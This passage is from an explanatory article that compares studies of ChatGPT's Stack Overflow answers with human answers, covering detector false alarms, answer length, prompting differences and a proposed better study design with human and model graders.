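The researchers then ran the detector on 50,000 real answers posted between November 2022 and April 2024, and it flagged 146 (0.3%). At the false alarm rate from the earlier test, it should have flagged about 670 even if people had written every answer, so the 0.3% can't be read as the share written by AI. The detector evidently behaved differently on ordinary posts, and it may have missed many AI answers. Moderators had presumably also deleted some AI answers before the researchers collected their sample.

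The researchers submitted 50 of the flagged posts for removal, and reviewers on the site accepted 47. This suggests that most of the flags were right, but it isn't an independent check, because the researchers had replaced the text of each post with a note that the content was AI-generated.

### Whether ChatGPT's answers are longer

The studies even disagree about something as simple as length. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

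| Study | Unit | Model's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Tokens | 266 | 214 |
| Xu and colleagues, Python | Tokens | 236 | 387 |
| Xu and colleagues, Java | Tokens | 219 | 345 |
| Delile and colleagues | Words | 289 | 93 |
| Hasan and colleagues, Python | Words, without the commonest ones | 116 | 340 |

GPT-3.5's answers were similar in length in the first two studies. The studies disagree mainly because the human answers were much longer in Xu and colleagues' sample. That sample included only Python and Java questions with more than five upvotes, which probably attract more thorough answers. Kabir and colleagues took a third of their sample from the least viewed pages on the site.

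Human answers also vary far more in length than ChatGPT's. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation (how far values typically lie from the average) was 246 tokens for human answers and 88 for ChatGPT's. The human answers averaged only 214 tokens, so there were many short answers and a few very long ones. In a small sample, a single answer like the one with 386 lines of registry code can noticeably raise the average.

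Average length is a poor guide to which answer in a typical pair is longer. In Xu and colleagues' study, human answers were on average more than 50% longer for both languages, yet GPT-3.5 gave the longer answer to 324 of the 624 questions.

Hasan and colleagues tested a different model and included only accepted answers that contained code, which excludes many short replies. They concluded that the model is more concise, while Kabir and colleagues found that 77% of GPT-3.5's answers were wordy. These findings don't contradict each other, because a short answer can still contain unnecessary material.

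### Prompts, single attempts and follow-up questions

The teams put their questions to GPT-3.5 in different ways. Kabir and colleagues kept the users' own wording. Xu and colleagues did too, but also told the model that it was a question-and-answer chatbot for programmers. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues wrote their own prompts from each question's title, technical content and keywords.

Tidied prompts may also help explain the 94%, because they leave less to misunderstand, and misunderstanding was GPT-3.5's most common kind of error on questions in their original form. None of these teams tested both the original and tidied versions of the same questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

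Most of the studies also graded only ChatGPT's first answer to each question. Kabir and colleagues explain that grading five answers to each question would have taken five times as long. Using a single attempt doesn't make the average score too high or too low, but it doesn't show how consistently the model fails on a given question. A score of 50% could mean that the model always fails on half the questions or that it fails half the time on every question, and asking again would help users only in the second case.

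The lack of follow-up questions probably made ChatGPT look worse than it was in practice. Kabir and colleagues rightly point out that further conversation isn't guaranteed to improve an answer. But the studies compared ChatGPT's first response with human answers whose writers had been able to read comments and correct mistakes before the researchers collected them.

### A comparison that would avoid these faults

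A better study would start with a random sample of new Stack Overflow questions, including those that never get an answer. The researchers would put each question to a current model within minutes of its posting, before anyone had replied. The model could then search the web, as people's own tools do, without finding the human answer it would be compared with, and it could not have memorized that answer. Ruling out memorization is important because Alebachew and colleagues, who collected 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about 134 Java projects, attribute much of the models' apparent success to it.

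Researchers would give the model each question exactly as posted, three times in separate chats. If the model asked for a missing detail, or if its code failed, a researcher would reply once with the information or the error message. For comparison, the study would use the top-rated human answer posted within a week, after any edits, and count a question without an answer as a failure. Because a model may have written some of those answers, the researchers would also pay experienced programmers to answer some of the questions under supervision and without AI.

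Graders would need several years' experience with the relevant technology. Before seeing the answers, they would write down what a correct one must contain. An editor would put all the answers into a similar style, since raters in the earlier studies recognised ChatGPT's more than 80% of the time. The graders would then run the code and give each answer separate marks for whether it solves the problem, how many false statements it makes and how serious the worst one is. Readers could apply a strict or a lenient definition of "correct" to the same data.

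Such a study could be fairly small because both sources answer the same questions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the questions that one source gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the human answer were right on 20% of questions and only the model's on 10%, about 235 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stack Overflow still receives that many in little more than a week. If two graders each spent 25 minutes on every answer, with four answers per question, the grading would take about 780 hours, compared with the 216 that Kabir and colleagues spent.

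A model judge could do part of this work if the researchers checked it properly. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes a good way to do so. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a different company than any of the models it graded, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of a human panel. The judge and the panel agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and their scores differed by an average of 5.2 points out of 100. The judge should also grade each answer separately, because *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* found that model judges generally do worse when they choose between two answers.
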